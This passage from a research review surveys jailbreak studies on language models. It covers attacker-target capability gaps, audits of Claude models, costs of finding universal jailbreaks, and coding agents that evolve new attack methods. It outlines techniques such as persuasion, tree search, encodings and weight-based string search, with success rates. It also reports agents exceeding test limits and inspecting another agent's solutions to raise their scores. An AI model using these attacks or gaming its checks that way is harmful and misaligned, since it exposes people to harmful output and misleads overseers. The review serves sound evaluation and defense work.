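The researchers describe all three as frontier models and place Grok in the same range of capability as the others on public benchmarks. If so, all nine gaps are small and the curve would predict similar rates for all nine pairs, but the observed rates run from 0% to 65%. The three self-attack rates, 0%, 28% and 65%, average 31%. This agrees with the curve but means little, because Nogueira and colleagues counted single conversations about six chosen subjects, whereas ASR@25 counts requests after many attempts.

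Opus was the best attacker against each of the three targets, followed by Qwen and then Grok. This supports part of the earlier work, since attacking skill seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. But Opus was also the easiest target, producing essays in 51% of conversations across the three attackers, compared with 24% for Qwen and 11% for Grok. On the curve, more capable models are both better attackers and tougher targets, so the Opus results suggest that one general score cannot represent both skills.

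In Nogueira and colleagues' results, attack success depended at least as much on which company trained the target as on which model attacked it. Average success ranged from 11% to 51% across targets, a spread of 40 points, and from 12% to 41% across attackers, a spread of 29. The researchers nevertheless regard the differences between attackers as the larger effect.

The study is an imperfect test of the curve for several reasons. A persuasive essay for creationism is much less dangerous than most HarmBench requests, and developers may not all want their models to refuse it. Opus often wrote climate-denial essays with a note attached saying that the text was one-sided, and these still counted as successes. Only one of the 90 conversations about Holocaust denial, the subject the targets resisted most, produced an essay. Qwen3.5 also judged every conversation, including those in which it was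 the attacker or target. A harmful-request benchmark with an independent judge could rank the targets differently.

Attackers also refused again, because nobody had unlocked these models. Nogueira and colleagues attributed Qwen's zero success rates as an attacker on racial differences and Holocaust denial to its own reluctance to argue for those positions, and Grok tended to get stuck in a cycle of refusals. The results therefore reflect both willingness and skill, as in the J2 study. Testing the curve at the frontier would require unlocked versions of such models, and for closed models only the developers could make them.

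### Benchmarks, training and extra attempts

MMLU-Pro becomes a less useful measure as models approach its maximum score. The logit scale magnifies small differences near the top, where errors in the answer key or a few questions leaked into training data can change a score by a point or two. If one model scores 0.90 and another 0.92, the curve predicts that the weaker model will jailbreak the stronger one on 23% of requests, and the stronger will jailbreak the weaker on 41%. For models at 0.50 and 0.52, the predictions are 28% and 34%. A harder benchmark would separate the strongest models better, but using one would require re-estimating k and b from new attacks.

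Training a model specifically to attack could also raise its success rate well above the curve. For example, after such training, Zhou and colleagues' small attacker outperformed the generally more capable DeepSeek-R1, a result that MMLU-Pro scores would not have predicted. An adversary with limited resources might find it easier to train a small specialized attacker than to obtain a model as capable as the target.

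A better scaffold can have a similar effect. For example, the search procedure in *Obscure but Effective* let GPT-3.5 Turbo break much newer targets. The curve shows what models of different ability achieved with four methods, and newer methods could change both its level and slope.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 31% over 25 attempts would imply about 1.5% per attempt, and 90 attempts would raise the rate to 74%. At 11% over 25 attempts, the attacker would need about 153 attempts to reach 50%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of more attempts. Still, an attacker with a large budget could make up for some of its lack of ability by trying more times, and falling prices for running models would help.

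Howe and colleagues measured this effect of computing power directly. As they gave attacks more computation, success rose smoothly against both ordinary targets and targets with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on itself. Attacks gained faster from additional computation than adversarial training did in every model they studied, although their trends suggest that larger, adversarially trained models could eventually give defenders the advantage.

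Their result does not contradict the prediction that success rates stay flat when attacker and target gain equally in capability. Panfilov and colleagues fixed the number of attempts and varied the models' ability, while Howe and colleagues varied the computation each side used. An attacker could fall behind its target in ability and still succeed more often if it made many more attempts. Success rates against new models therefore depend on computation and safety training as well as the capability gap. A forecast based on the gap alone needs checking against successive model releases, as a 2026 audit did with abliterated attackers.

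## Jailbreak resistance across successive model releases

Ideally, researchers would test whether developers are making their models harder to jailbreak by running the same attacker against each new release, with the same requests, budget and judge. No published comparison keeps all of these constant across many releases, so differences in the results may partly reflect changes in the test setup.

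### Models that attack themselves

Kritz and colleagues persuaded models to help with jailbreaking, then had each of these J2 attackers attack a copy of itself on 50 HarmBench requests, mostly about weapons, cybersecurity and other crimes. They used the same persuasion conversation and judge for every attacker and allowed up to ten cycles per request. The attackers had to invent their own strategies, without any written by humans. Over 12 months of releases, success rates rose by a reported 28% for Claude models, 66% for Gemini and 66% for OpenAI.

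Kritz and colleagues do not give the starting rates or say whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. Percentage points are much more likely. With 50 requests, each success adds 2 points to a model's rate, so two models' rates must differ by an even number of points, and all three reported increases are even. A relative increase would round to 66% only if successes rose from 29 to 48, and this would have to be true of both the Gemini and the OpenAI models. This reasoning assumes that each figure compares two individual models, not two averages. If the increases are in percentage points, the Gemini and OpenAI rates started at 34% or lower and ended at 66% or higher.

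Even a large rise in the self-attack rate does not show that models became easier to jailbreak, because each new release changes both the attacker and the target. Suppose an old model jailbreaks itself on 30% of requests and its successor on 20%, while the successor jailbreaks itself on 70%. The self-attack rate has more than doubled, even though the newer model is the more resistant target. Kritz and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a low rate can mean either a robust target or a weak attacker.

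Better attackers probably account for much of the rise in attack success. Gemini 1.5 Pro jailbroke itself on 91.0% of requests in the main J2 experiments. If the same model produced the low first result in the Gemini series, it was already vulnerable but seldom succeeded as an attacker without the human-written strategies and larger budget of the main experiments. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different requests. Testing the old attackers on the new targets, and the new attackers on the old ones, would separate the effect of stronger attackers from that of changes in the targets' resistance.

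### An audit of three Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), who heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. The attackers were abliterated Qwen models, chosen so that attacker refusals would not lower the results.

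The audit used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, fraud, misinformation and child safety. Franco ran the tree search TAP, the one-shot persuasion method PAP, the refinement loop PAIR, and h4rm3l, a set of six fixed ways of disguising a request, such as encoding it, splitting up its text or placing it in a role-play template. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, where an attempt is one complete run of a method on one request, however many prompts it sends.

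| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| h4rm3l | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Only the TAP and PAP results cover every request for all three targets. The PAIR runs covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus and 27 for Fable 5, and Franco abandoned the Fable 5.1 run because of its cost.

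The combined row has 15,652 attempts per target, so chance cannot explain the differences. Fable 5 was about twice as resistant as Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was less resistant than either. Almost all of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 comes from persuasion, since their TAP counts differ by only 18 out of 7,826 requests.

The six fixed disguises rarely worked. In 46,956 attempts on each target, they succeeded 80 times against Opus and 17 times against Fable 5. Even if all 80 successes against Opus were on different requests, the disguises together would have worked on only about 1% of the requests. An attack that rewrites each request to suit its content is evidently much harder to block than a template applied unchanged to every request.

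Success also varied greatly by subject. The next table combines TAP and PAP for three of the ten categories.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child safety | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.21% | 1.72% | 13.52% |

Fable 5.1 kept most of the improvement in cybersecurity but lost all of the improvement in crime and economic harm. Its worst subcategory was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Opus was weakest on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, and Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company that uses a model for customer service might therefore rank the three differently from one that uses it for programming.

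### Apparent successes that the judges rejected

During each attack, a single model scored the target's replies and flagged apparent successes. Franco then sent every flagged attempt to five judge models from different companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful, and 3,217 of the 6,840 flagged attempts (47%) met that standard.

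The rejections changed the PAIR results most. The first scorer flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 PAIR attempts on Opus as successful, or 49%. The panel confirmed only 333 of those, or 7.66% of all attempts. Relying on the first scorer alone would have overstated PAIR's success rate about sixfold.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was much stricter than the other four judges, rating 20.0% of the flagged attempts harmful while they rated between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful. Four votes therefore usually meant that every judge except Gemini agreed. Fable 5 was the most resistant model however many votes Franco required, but the order of Opus and Fable 5.1 depended on that number. With one vote required, Opus had a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1, at 10.39% against 9.91%. With all five required, Fable 5.1's rate was three times Opus's, at 4.11% against 1.37%.

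No one has manually checked a large sample of the verdicts. Franco read a small number and found that about a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse but then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognise. Franco counts such replies as jailbreaks. That is clearly right for working malware, but less clearly right for information that also appears in books for victims of abuse. Fable 5.1 did worst on this second kind of request, so some of its apparent decline could reflect a decision to discuss sensitive subjects more openly.

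### How often the targets answered

A target can avoid a jailbreak by returning nothing at all, and the three models did this at very different rates.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success when the target replied | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP success when the target replied | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus under TAP almost disappears when empty replies are excluded, so the advantage came mainly from Fable 5 returning more of them. An empty reply is useless to an attacker, so the overall rates remain the better measure of protection. But a model that returns empty replies this often under attack may also return them when legitimate users ask about sensitive subjects. The audit included no harmless requests to test this.

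For persuasion, by contrast, Fable 5.1's higher reply rate explains very little of the increase in the PAP rate, from 0.42% for Fable 5 to 7.63%. Fable 5.1 replied to about 80% of the PAP attempts, compared with about 61% for Fable 5. If it had been as resistant as Fable 5 whenever it replied, the extra replies would have raised the PAP rate to only about 0.55%.

### A different attacker for the newest model

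Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with an abliterated Qwen3 32B as the attacker. Some months later, the audit of Fable 5.1 used an abliterated Qwen3.8 27B, because the first attacker was no longer the strongest available. The results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can therefore be compared directly, but any difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could be due to the change of attacker as well as the change of target.

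Franco gives three reasons to think that the new attacker does not explain the whole difference:

- A stronger attacker should have raised success by a similar factor under both methods, but success rose 18-fold under PAP and by less than double under TAP.
- A stronger attacker should not have made the target look safer, yet TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%.
- The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

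None of these points is conclusive. PAP has one chance to write a convincing message, while TAP can recover from a poor start, so a model that writes better might help PAP more than TAP. On child safety, PAP's successes rose from 1 to 34 while TAP's fell, leaving the combined rate almost unchanged. A newer model can also be considerably more capable than an older one of the same size, which is presumably why Franco switched.

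The scoring also changed between rounds. Qwen3.7 Max guided the TAP search and flagged apparent successes in the first round, but the attacker did both in the second. The panel confirmed 93.8% of what the new scorer flagged under TAP, compared with 54.4% for Opus and 59.9% for Fable 5. This suggests the new scorer was stricter and may have missed more real successes, which the panel could not recover because it reviewed only flagged attempts. The change could partly explain the fall in child-safety successes under TAP.

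The size of the increase under PAP is better evidence. The odds of success rose almost 20-fold. On Panfilov and colleagues' capability-gap curve, a stronger attacker could explain that increase only if its MMLU-Pro score had risen by as much as from 70% to 93%. Replacing one mid-sized Qwen model with another is unlikely to produce such a large gain, so Fable 5.1 is probably more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5. The smaller increase under TAP could easily come from the change of attacker. Rerunning the Fable 5 tests with the newer Qwen would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

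### What a weaker attacker can establish

Both Qwen attackers are far smaller and less capable than the models they attacked. Their successes still count, because the harm in a reply doesn't depend on which model wrote the prompt. The audit therefore sets a lower bound on the targets' vulnerability. Its attackers got Fable 5.1 to produce 1,282 confirmed harmful replies, and a better attacker could presumably have obtained at least as many.

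Failed attacks by less capable models reveal much less about a target's robustness than successful ones. The capability-gap curve predicts a success rate of about 7% for an attacker one logit behind its target, compared with 31% for an equally capable attacker. The 2.72% success rate against Fable 5 could therefore mean that Anthropic trained it well, or only that it was much more capable than the attacker, Qwen3 32B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet likewise seemed fairly robust in the J2 experiments until o3 attacked it.

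The searches were also small. Franco limited TAP to three rounds, compared with ten in the original TAP paper, and gave PAP a single try. More than half of the successful TAP searches against the two Fable models succeeded in the first round, and Franco concludes that further rounds would add little. This may be true for these attackers, but J2 attackers kept improving over many cycles because they could learn from their failures.

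A fixed, weak attacker would also make new models look safer as they became more capable, even if developers did no additional safety work. Moving to a newer attacker, as Franco did, avoids that problem but makes the results harder to compare. An audit could get the benefits of both by running the old and new attackers on each release.

Comparisons between releases also need to keep the target's system prompt the same, because a change in a company's default prompt could look like a change in the model. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the target's system prompt, giving the model one of five ordinary personalities. One attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. These are small, old models,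 and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes.

### The cost of finding a reusable jailbreak

Franco's attackers wrote a new prompt for each request. A universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most requests about a subject, would be more useful to someone planning a serious crime. Timm, Struppek and colleagues, mainly at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, searched for universal jailbreaks in June and July 2026 (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Their tests covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal for a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five domains.

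The researchers collected 67 jailbreak building blocks from papers, code repositories and online forums. A typical jailbreak combined a way of presenting the request with additions such as a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, they tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. To save money, they tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then on 24 others, and ran the full set only if the combination succeeded on at least half of the requests both times.

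The leaderboard excludes attacks that adapt to the target's replies, including PAIR, TAP and the J2 attackers. It therefore measures resistance to fixed techniques, not to an attacker model that revises its prompts after refusals.

| Target | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
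| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's combinations were far more successful than the random ones, but they exploited the same weaknesses. With few exceptions, both did best in the same domains.

The dollar figures are more useful for ranking models than as actual prices, because they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and they depend on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, while the technical report also gives $206. The lower figure is probably total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher one is an estimate of what an attacker would spend to screen combinations one at a time and confirm the first reliable one, with an allowance for near-duplicates. The order of the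 models is the same under both methods.

For Claude and GPT, the cost is a statistical lower bound. Random search found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 combinations, which implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations would work. The researchers calculated the minimum cost from that limit, so a larger search that also found none would have given a higher minimum. The same minimum applies to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where random search also found none.

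The biology results need particular care because the automated judges missed a third of the jailbreaks that humans judged successful in that domain. If the misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. They probably aren't, since the expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology against the older Grok 4.3, but they still make the threshold much harder to reach. Across all domains, the judges missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, so Grok and Gemini are probably more vulnerable than their totals suggest.

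Timm and colleagues also tested three older models. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology, compared with ten for Grok 4.3, but it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more in each of the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors, so the test cannot show whether those successors are more resistant.

Opus 4.8's perfect result is consistent with Franco's audit, in which attackers succeeded on about a fifth of the requests for developing software exploits. The fixed disguises in that audit also failed against Opus. A model can resist every fixed technique and still comply with prompts written for particular requests. Static tests can identify poorly defended models with little effort, but they don't show how a well-defended model will fare against an attacker that adapts.

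### Expert hours per jailbreak

The time human attackers need to jailbreak a model is another measure of progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed models released six months apart. The institute's red-teamers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. A public attack worked on the first, but they had to invent a new one for the second. They have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested.

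The same team tested both models, which makes this comparison fairer than one between unrelated attackers. If the red-teamers improved in those six months, resistance rose by more than the hours suggest. But each figure comes from a single search, and search times depend heavily on luck. The UK AI Security Institute also does not say that the two models came from the same company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking recent models from different companies could take anywhere from about 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the 40-fold difference could therefore come from differences between companies rather than between generations.

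The improvement is also narrow. One model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Companies have put most of their effort into biology, including extra models that monitor conversations for that subject. A release can therefore be much safer in the area its developer describes in detail without being any safer in others.

More capable models were not reliably more robust. In a public competition where people attacked AI agents, the models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in defenses. The competition result appears to conflict with Panfilov and colleagues' finding that capable targets are harder to break, but the attackers in that study had fixed abilities well below those of the best targets.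 People can change their approach when a simple trick stops working, so a target's capability may hinder them less than it hindered those attackers.

### Which developers improved

Anthropic's models show the best-documented improvement in jailbreak resistance and the clearest reversal. Fable 5 was more resistant than Opus 4.8, especially in cybersecurity, when tested with the same attacker, requests and judges. Fable 5.1 was less resistant than Fable 5, but it was tested with a different attacker, so the size of the decline is uncertain. It was still much more resistant than Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity.

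OpenAI's recent models also resist fixed techniques well, but the leaderboard cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5, since neither had a universal jailbreak. There is evidence of progress over a longer period, as Zhang and colleagues' best multi-turn attack was much less successful against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, improved its defenses in biology between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 but made no general progress in the other four domains. The leaderboard covers only one Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was easy to jailbreak in every domain except biology. The J2 series included several Gemini models but cannot show whether Google's defenses got better or worse, because the attacker changed with every release.

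Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest defenses to more than a year of work on several layers of protection, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They include filters on prompts and replies, and monitors that examine a model's reasoning or internal activity. These protections focus on the most dangerous subjects, which would explain why Fable 5.1 could become much easier to persuade on fraud and manipulation while remaining hard to break on cybersecurity.

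## Coding agents that develop new attack methods

In most of the experiments so far, people designed the attack method and a model carried it out. PAIR's attacker, for example, can rewrite a prompt, but it cannot change what feedback it gets or when it stops. During 2026, several teams gave the design work to coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and edit programs. The agent receives attack methods as code, tests them, studies the failures and rewrites the code. Versions that do better become starting points for later ones.

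In *AgenticRed* (2026), an early example, a model programmed several new red-teaming systems in each generation, and only the best performers entered the archive it drew on for the next. *AutoRISE* (2026) tested how much freedom such an agent needs. Success was lowest when the agent could change only an attack's parameters, higher when it could work with a library, and highest when it could rewrite the whole program. With full freedom, it beat the strongest earlier method by 17.0 percentage points on standard targets, for $116 in fees. The agent's weights never changed, whereas in *GPT-Red* (2026) the developer trained the attacker for the job.

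### How RedDarwin develops attacks

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) began *RedDarwin* with 47 published jailbreak methods, including PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo. They turned each one into a program that takes a harmful request and a target, runs the attack and returns the full transcript. The agent working on these programs was Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Kimi K3 could revise one method, combine two or invent a new one. When inventing, it had no assigned starting point, but it could consult the existing collection and the records of earlier tests. Each candidate went through the same loop:

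1. The agent proposes a change and writes the code.
2. The program attacks four development targets, using a set of 50 AdvBench requests.
3. The agent reads the complete transcripts and diagnoses the failures.
4. It changes the code and tests it again.
5. The finished candidate joins the collection only if its average success rate across the four targets beats that of the method or methods it came from. An invention has to beat related methods.

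The development targets were Qwen3.7 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Rejected candidates were removed from the collection, but their test records stayed available. One rejected combination scored 24 points below its better parent, but the agent reused a component of it in two later combinations. One of those succeeded on all 50 requests against all four targets.

The most successful methods do not necessarily make the best ingredients, so RedDarwin chooses methods to combine by how well their earlier offspring did. For each method i, it draws a random number

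θᵢ ~ Beta(1 + Sᵢ, 1 + Fᵢ),

where Sᵢ is the sum of the offspring's success rates and Fᵢ is the sum of their failure rates. Methods with higher draws are more likely to become parents. With n offspring, the average draw is (1 + Sᵢ) / (2 + n). A method with no offspring therefore averages 0.50, one with two offspring at 90% and 80% averages 0.68, and one with ten offspring averaging 30% gets 0.33. Because the draws are random, an untested method sometimes beats a proven one, so the search keeps exploring.

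The agent produced 72 candidates: 47 revisions, 15 combinations and 10 inventions. RedDarwin kept 65 of them. On average, developing one candidate took 156 calls to the model and about seven hours, including tests and pauses.

### Gains in development and on new targets

Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised their mean success rate from 18.8% to 47.3% of requests. TAP's rate rose from 32.5% to 91.5%, while Crescendo's rose only from 45.5% to 52.0% and PAIR's from 18.5% to 22.5%. The combined methods beat the better of their source methods by an average of 10.7 percentage points, and the ten new methods averaged 83.2%.

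Success differed greatly between targets. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, the hardest of the four, the average success rate rose from about 5% to 13%, calculated from the results that Ma and colleagues list. Eighteen of the revised methods never succeeded against Luna, and only five succeeded on more than half of the requests. PAIR's success rate against it fell from 6% to zero, which the loop allowed because it used only the average across targets. However, an attacker needs only one method that works, and revised TAP succeeded on 92% of the requests against Luna.

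The agent had tested its code repeatedly on the same requests and targets, so some of the gains might not have carried over to others. Ma and colleagues therefore froze the collection and tested 11 of the best new methods and the five best originals on 50 StrongREJECT requests. They added three targets that the agent had not used in development: GLM-5.3 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiniMax M3. The table gives average success rates, some of them calculated from the paper's detailed results.

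| Test | New methods | Original methods |
|---|---|---|
| Development requests and targets | 92% | 50% |
| New requests, development targets | 85% | 39% |
| New requests and new targets | 65% | 38% |

The new methods lost 7 points when the requests changed and another 20 when the targets changed. The original methods did almost equally well on both groups of targets, so the new targets were probably not much harder. More likely, the agent had partly fitted its methods to the weaknesses of the development targets. The new methods still scored 27 points higher than the originals.

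The ranking of methods also changed. One method's success rate fell from 96.5% on the development requests to 12% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, while another's rose from 78% to 84%. An attacker facing an unfamiliar target therefore benefits from having several methods to try.

### Ten queries against frontier models

In the final test, Kimi K3 could choose any method from the collection, alter it, or write new code in response to the target's replies. It could send the target at most ten messages for each of the 50 StrongREJECT requests. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the number of successes and cover only the chance variation from using 50 requests.

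| Target | Requests broken within ten queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 67–89% |

Kimi K3 never needed more than four queries against GPT-5.6 Sol. Its first query alone succeeded more often against both Sol and Sonnet than any of three other systems did with all ten queries. Those systems were TAP; AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies from earlier successes; and *JailbreakSkill* (2026), which also refines, combines and discovers methods.

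The comparison favors RedDarwin in some respects. Ten queries is a tight limit for TAP, which had needed an average of 22.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The limit also covers only messages to the target, not the computation used to develop the collection. Kimi K3 carried its record of which methods worked from one request to the next, as JailbreakSkill's planner did, so by the last request it could have learned from up to 490 earlier messages to the same target.

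A version of DeepSeek V4 Flash judged all the replies, and only its top score of five counted as a success. The same model had guided development as the judge, so the agent could have learned to produce replies that this judge overrated. One of the four development targets was a later version of the judge.

Two people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts; the first agreed with 95 and the second with 96. The judge counted 47 successes, while the two people counted 42 and 45, so the first person must have rejected five of the judge's successes and the second three. The judge therefore passed between 5% and 9% of the replies that a person considered failures. Over ten attempts, such errors can inflate the success rate.

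The inflation is probably modest. Kimi K3 found an average of 2.6 different successful methods per request, so many successes did not depend on a single verdict. A second judge not used during development would have been a stronger check, as one was in the J2 experiments.

The perfect score against GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker evidence of success against unfamiliar models than the results for Sonnet and Gemini, because GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family as Sol, was a development target. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the two may share weaknesses. GPT-OSS 120B also comes from OpenAI. No Claude or Gemini model was used in development.

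The 100% is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Sol, because Kimi K3 could use a different method for every request and StrongREJECT covers a wider range of harms. Sonnet's 92% is much higher than the single-digit rates in Franco's audit of other Claude models, partly because the audit used different requests, weaker attackers and a stricter panel of judges.

### Separating the agent from its library

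Kimi K3's results depend on both its own skill and the collection of methods. To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues tested Kimi K3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 against Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 requests, with and without the collection.

| Agent | Methods available | One query | Five queries | Ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | None | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 47 originals | 10% | 50% | 50% |
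| Kimi K3 | Full collection | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | None | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Grok 4.6 | Full collection | 5% | 45% | 50% |

Without any methods, Kimi K3 broke five requests and Grok 4.6 broke six. The full collection of methods raised Kimi K3's total to 15, a gain that chance is unlikely to explain. The published methods alone accounted for five of the ten additional requests. The versions that the agent had developed accounted for the other five, but with so few requests, the size of their contribution is uncertain. The developed methods helped most clearly on the first query, before the agent had seen any of the target's replies to that request.

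Grok 4.6 gained only four requests, which could be chance. The collection may suit Kimi K3 better because Kimi K3 wrote it, or Grok may be worse at choosing and adapting a method. Ma and colleagues do not separate cooperation from skill, so occasional refusals could also have held Grok back. Letting Grok develop its own collection from the same 47 originals would help distinguish these explanations.

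### Attack algorithms that use the target's weights

RedDarwin's agent could see only its targets' responses. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents much more access and asked them to improve on GCG and similar algorithms, which use a model's weights to search for attack strings.

The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, did not write these strings itself. It rewrote the program that searches for them, with the aim of minimizing

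L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Here x is the full prompt, including the string, and t₁, t₂, … are the tokens of the desired output. The loss L falls as that output becomes more probable and reaches zero when it is certain.

The agent started with the code and scores for 33 existing methods. In each round, it read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and examined the outcome. The loop ran without human help unless the agent got stuck or began to cheat.

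The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for other systems. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful request as harmless. This would get the request past a filter but would not by itself produce a harmful answer. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithms from two separate runs of the agent succeeded on 75% and 80% of these, compared with 48% for the best human-designed algorithm.

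In an earlier version of the paper, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues reported 40% for the agent and at most 10% for existing methods. The absolute rates changed a lot between versions, but the agent led by at least 30 points in both.

In a second experiment, the agent developed algorithms that forced three small models to output random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms, without further development, on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model is processing. The agent's best algorithms succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best human-designed algorithm succeeded in 82%. The attacks only had to make the model print a fixed word, so the results measure control over the output more than harm.

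Before the comparison in this second experiment, the researchers tuned 25 human-designed algorithms with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, using 100 trials for each. The agent's advantage therefore came from more than adjusting settings. However, the researchers found little fundamental novelty in its algorithms, most of which recombined ideas from published methods.

The agents also depended heavily on those published methods. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss in development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. GPT-5.5's best loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03 under the same restriction. Earlier human work was also important in the RedDarwin ablation, where the 47 published methods alone doubled Kimi K3's success.

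Once the agents ran out of legitimate improvements, they looked for ways around the test. Opus 4.6 exceeded the permitted string length and started new searches from earlier answers, which improved its development score but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 detected that another agent was using the same processors, inspected that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. A separate set of test requests is essential when an agent can edit the attack program, because a better development score may only reflect a flaw in the test.

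Claudini's algorithms need the target's weights, so people outside Anthropic or OpenAI cannot run them directly on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. RedDarwin's methods take longer to develop and involve much more guesswork, but they require only ordinary access to the target.

### Whether the agents refused

None of these agents appears to have needed the kind of persuasion that Kritz and colleagues used. In RedDarwin, Kimi K3 finished developing all 72 candidates and then attacked the targets itself. Ma and colleagues describe no persuasion step and do not report a refusal rate. This suggests that the agents generally cooperated, though they may have refused occasionally.

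Claudini's agents also did the work, and the paper reports no refusals or attempts to persuade them. The wording of the task may have made them more likely to agree, because the standing instruction described the agent as an automated researcher designing optimization methods to reduce a loss, which sounds like ordinary machine-learning research. But the instruction also told the agent to study existing attack methods, so it did not conceal the purpose.

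Neutral wording cannot explain every case. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 run a research program with the explicit aim of getting other coding agents to take harmful actions. Before a sub-agent designed each attack, the researcher agent had to state why the attack should work and what evidence would disprove that explanation. Attacks based on these explanations succeeded on 47.0% of new test cases, with one attempt per case, compared with 32.8% for the strongest earlier method. Mao and colleagues report neither refusals nor persuasion in these experiments.

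This cooperation contrasts with the refusals Rahman and colleagues met when they searched for an attacker model. They wrote that reproducible red teaming depends on the "incidental availability of a compliant model". They had asked models to pursue specific harmful requests in conversation, whereas a coding agent spends much of its time programming and analyzing results. That difference could explain the contrast, but Kimi K3 also pursued specific harmful requests in its final test. The studies also used different models. To compare the tasks directly, researchers could give both to the same models and count the refusals in each.

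A company can also restrict security work by agents on its own service from outside the model, even if the model itself might have continued. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested coding agents on the related task of finding vulnerabilities in mobile apps. Both agents that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ran into a block imposed by Anthropic, with 86 refused turns across 66 runs. A block did not always end the run.

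### Open-weight agents and the need for persuasion

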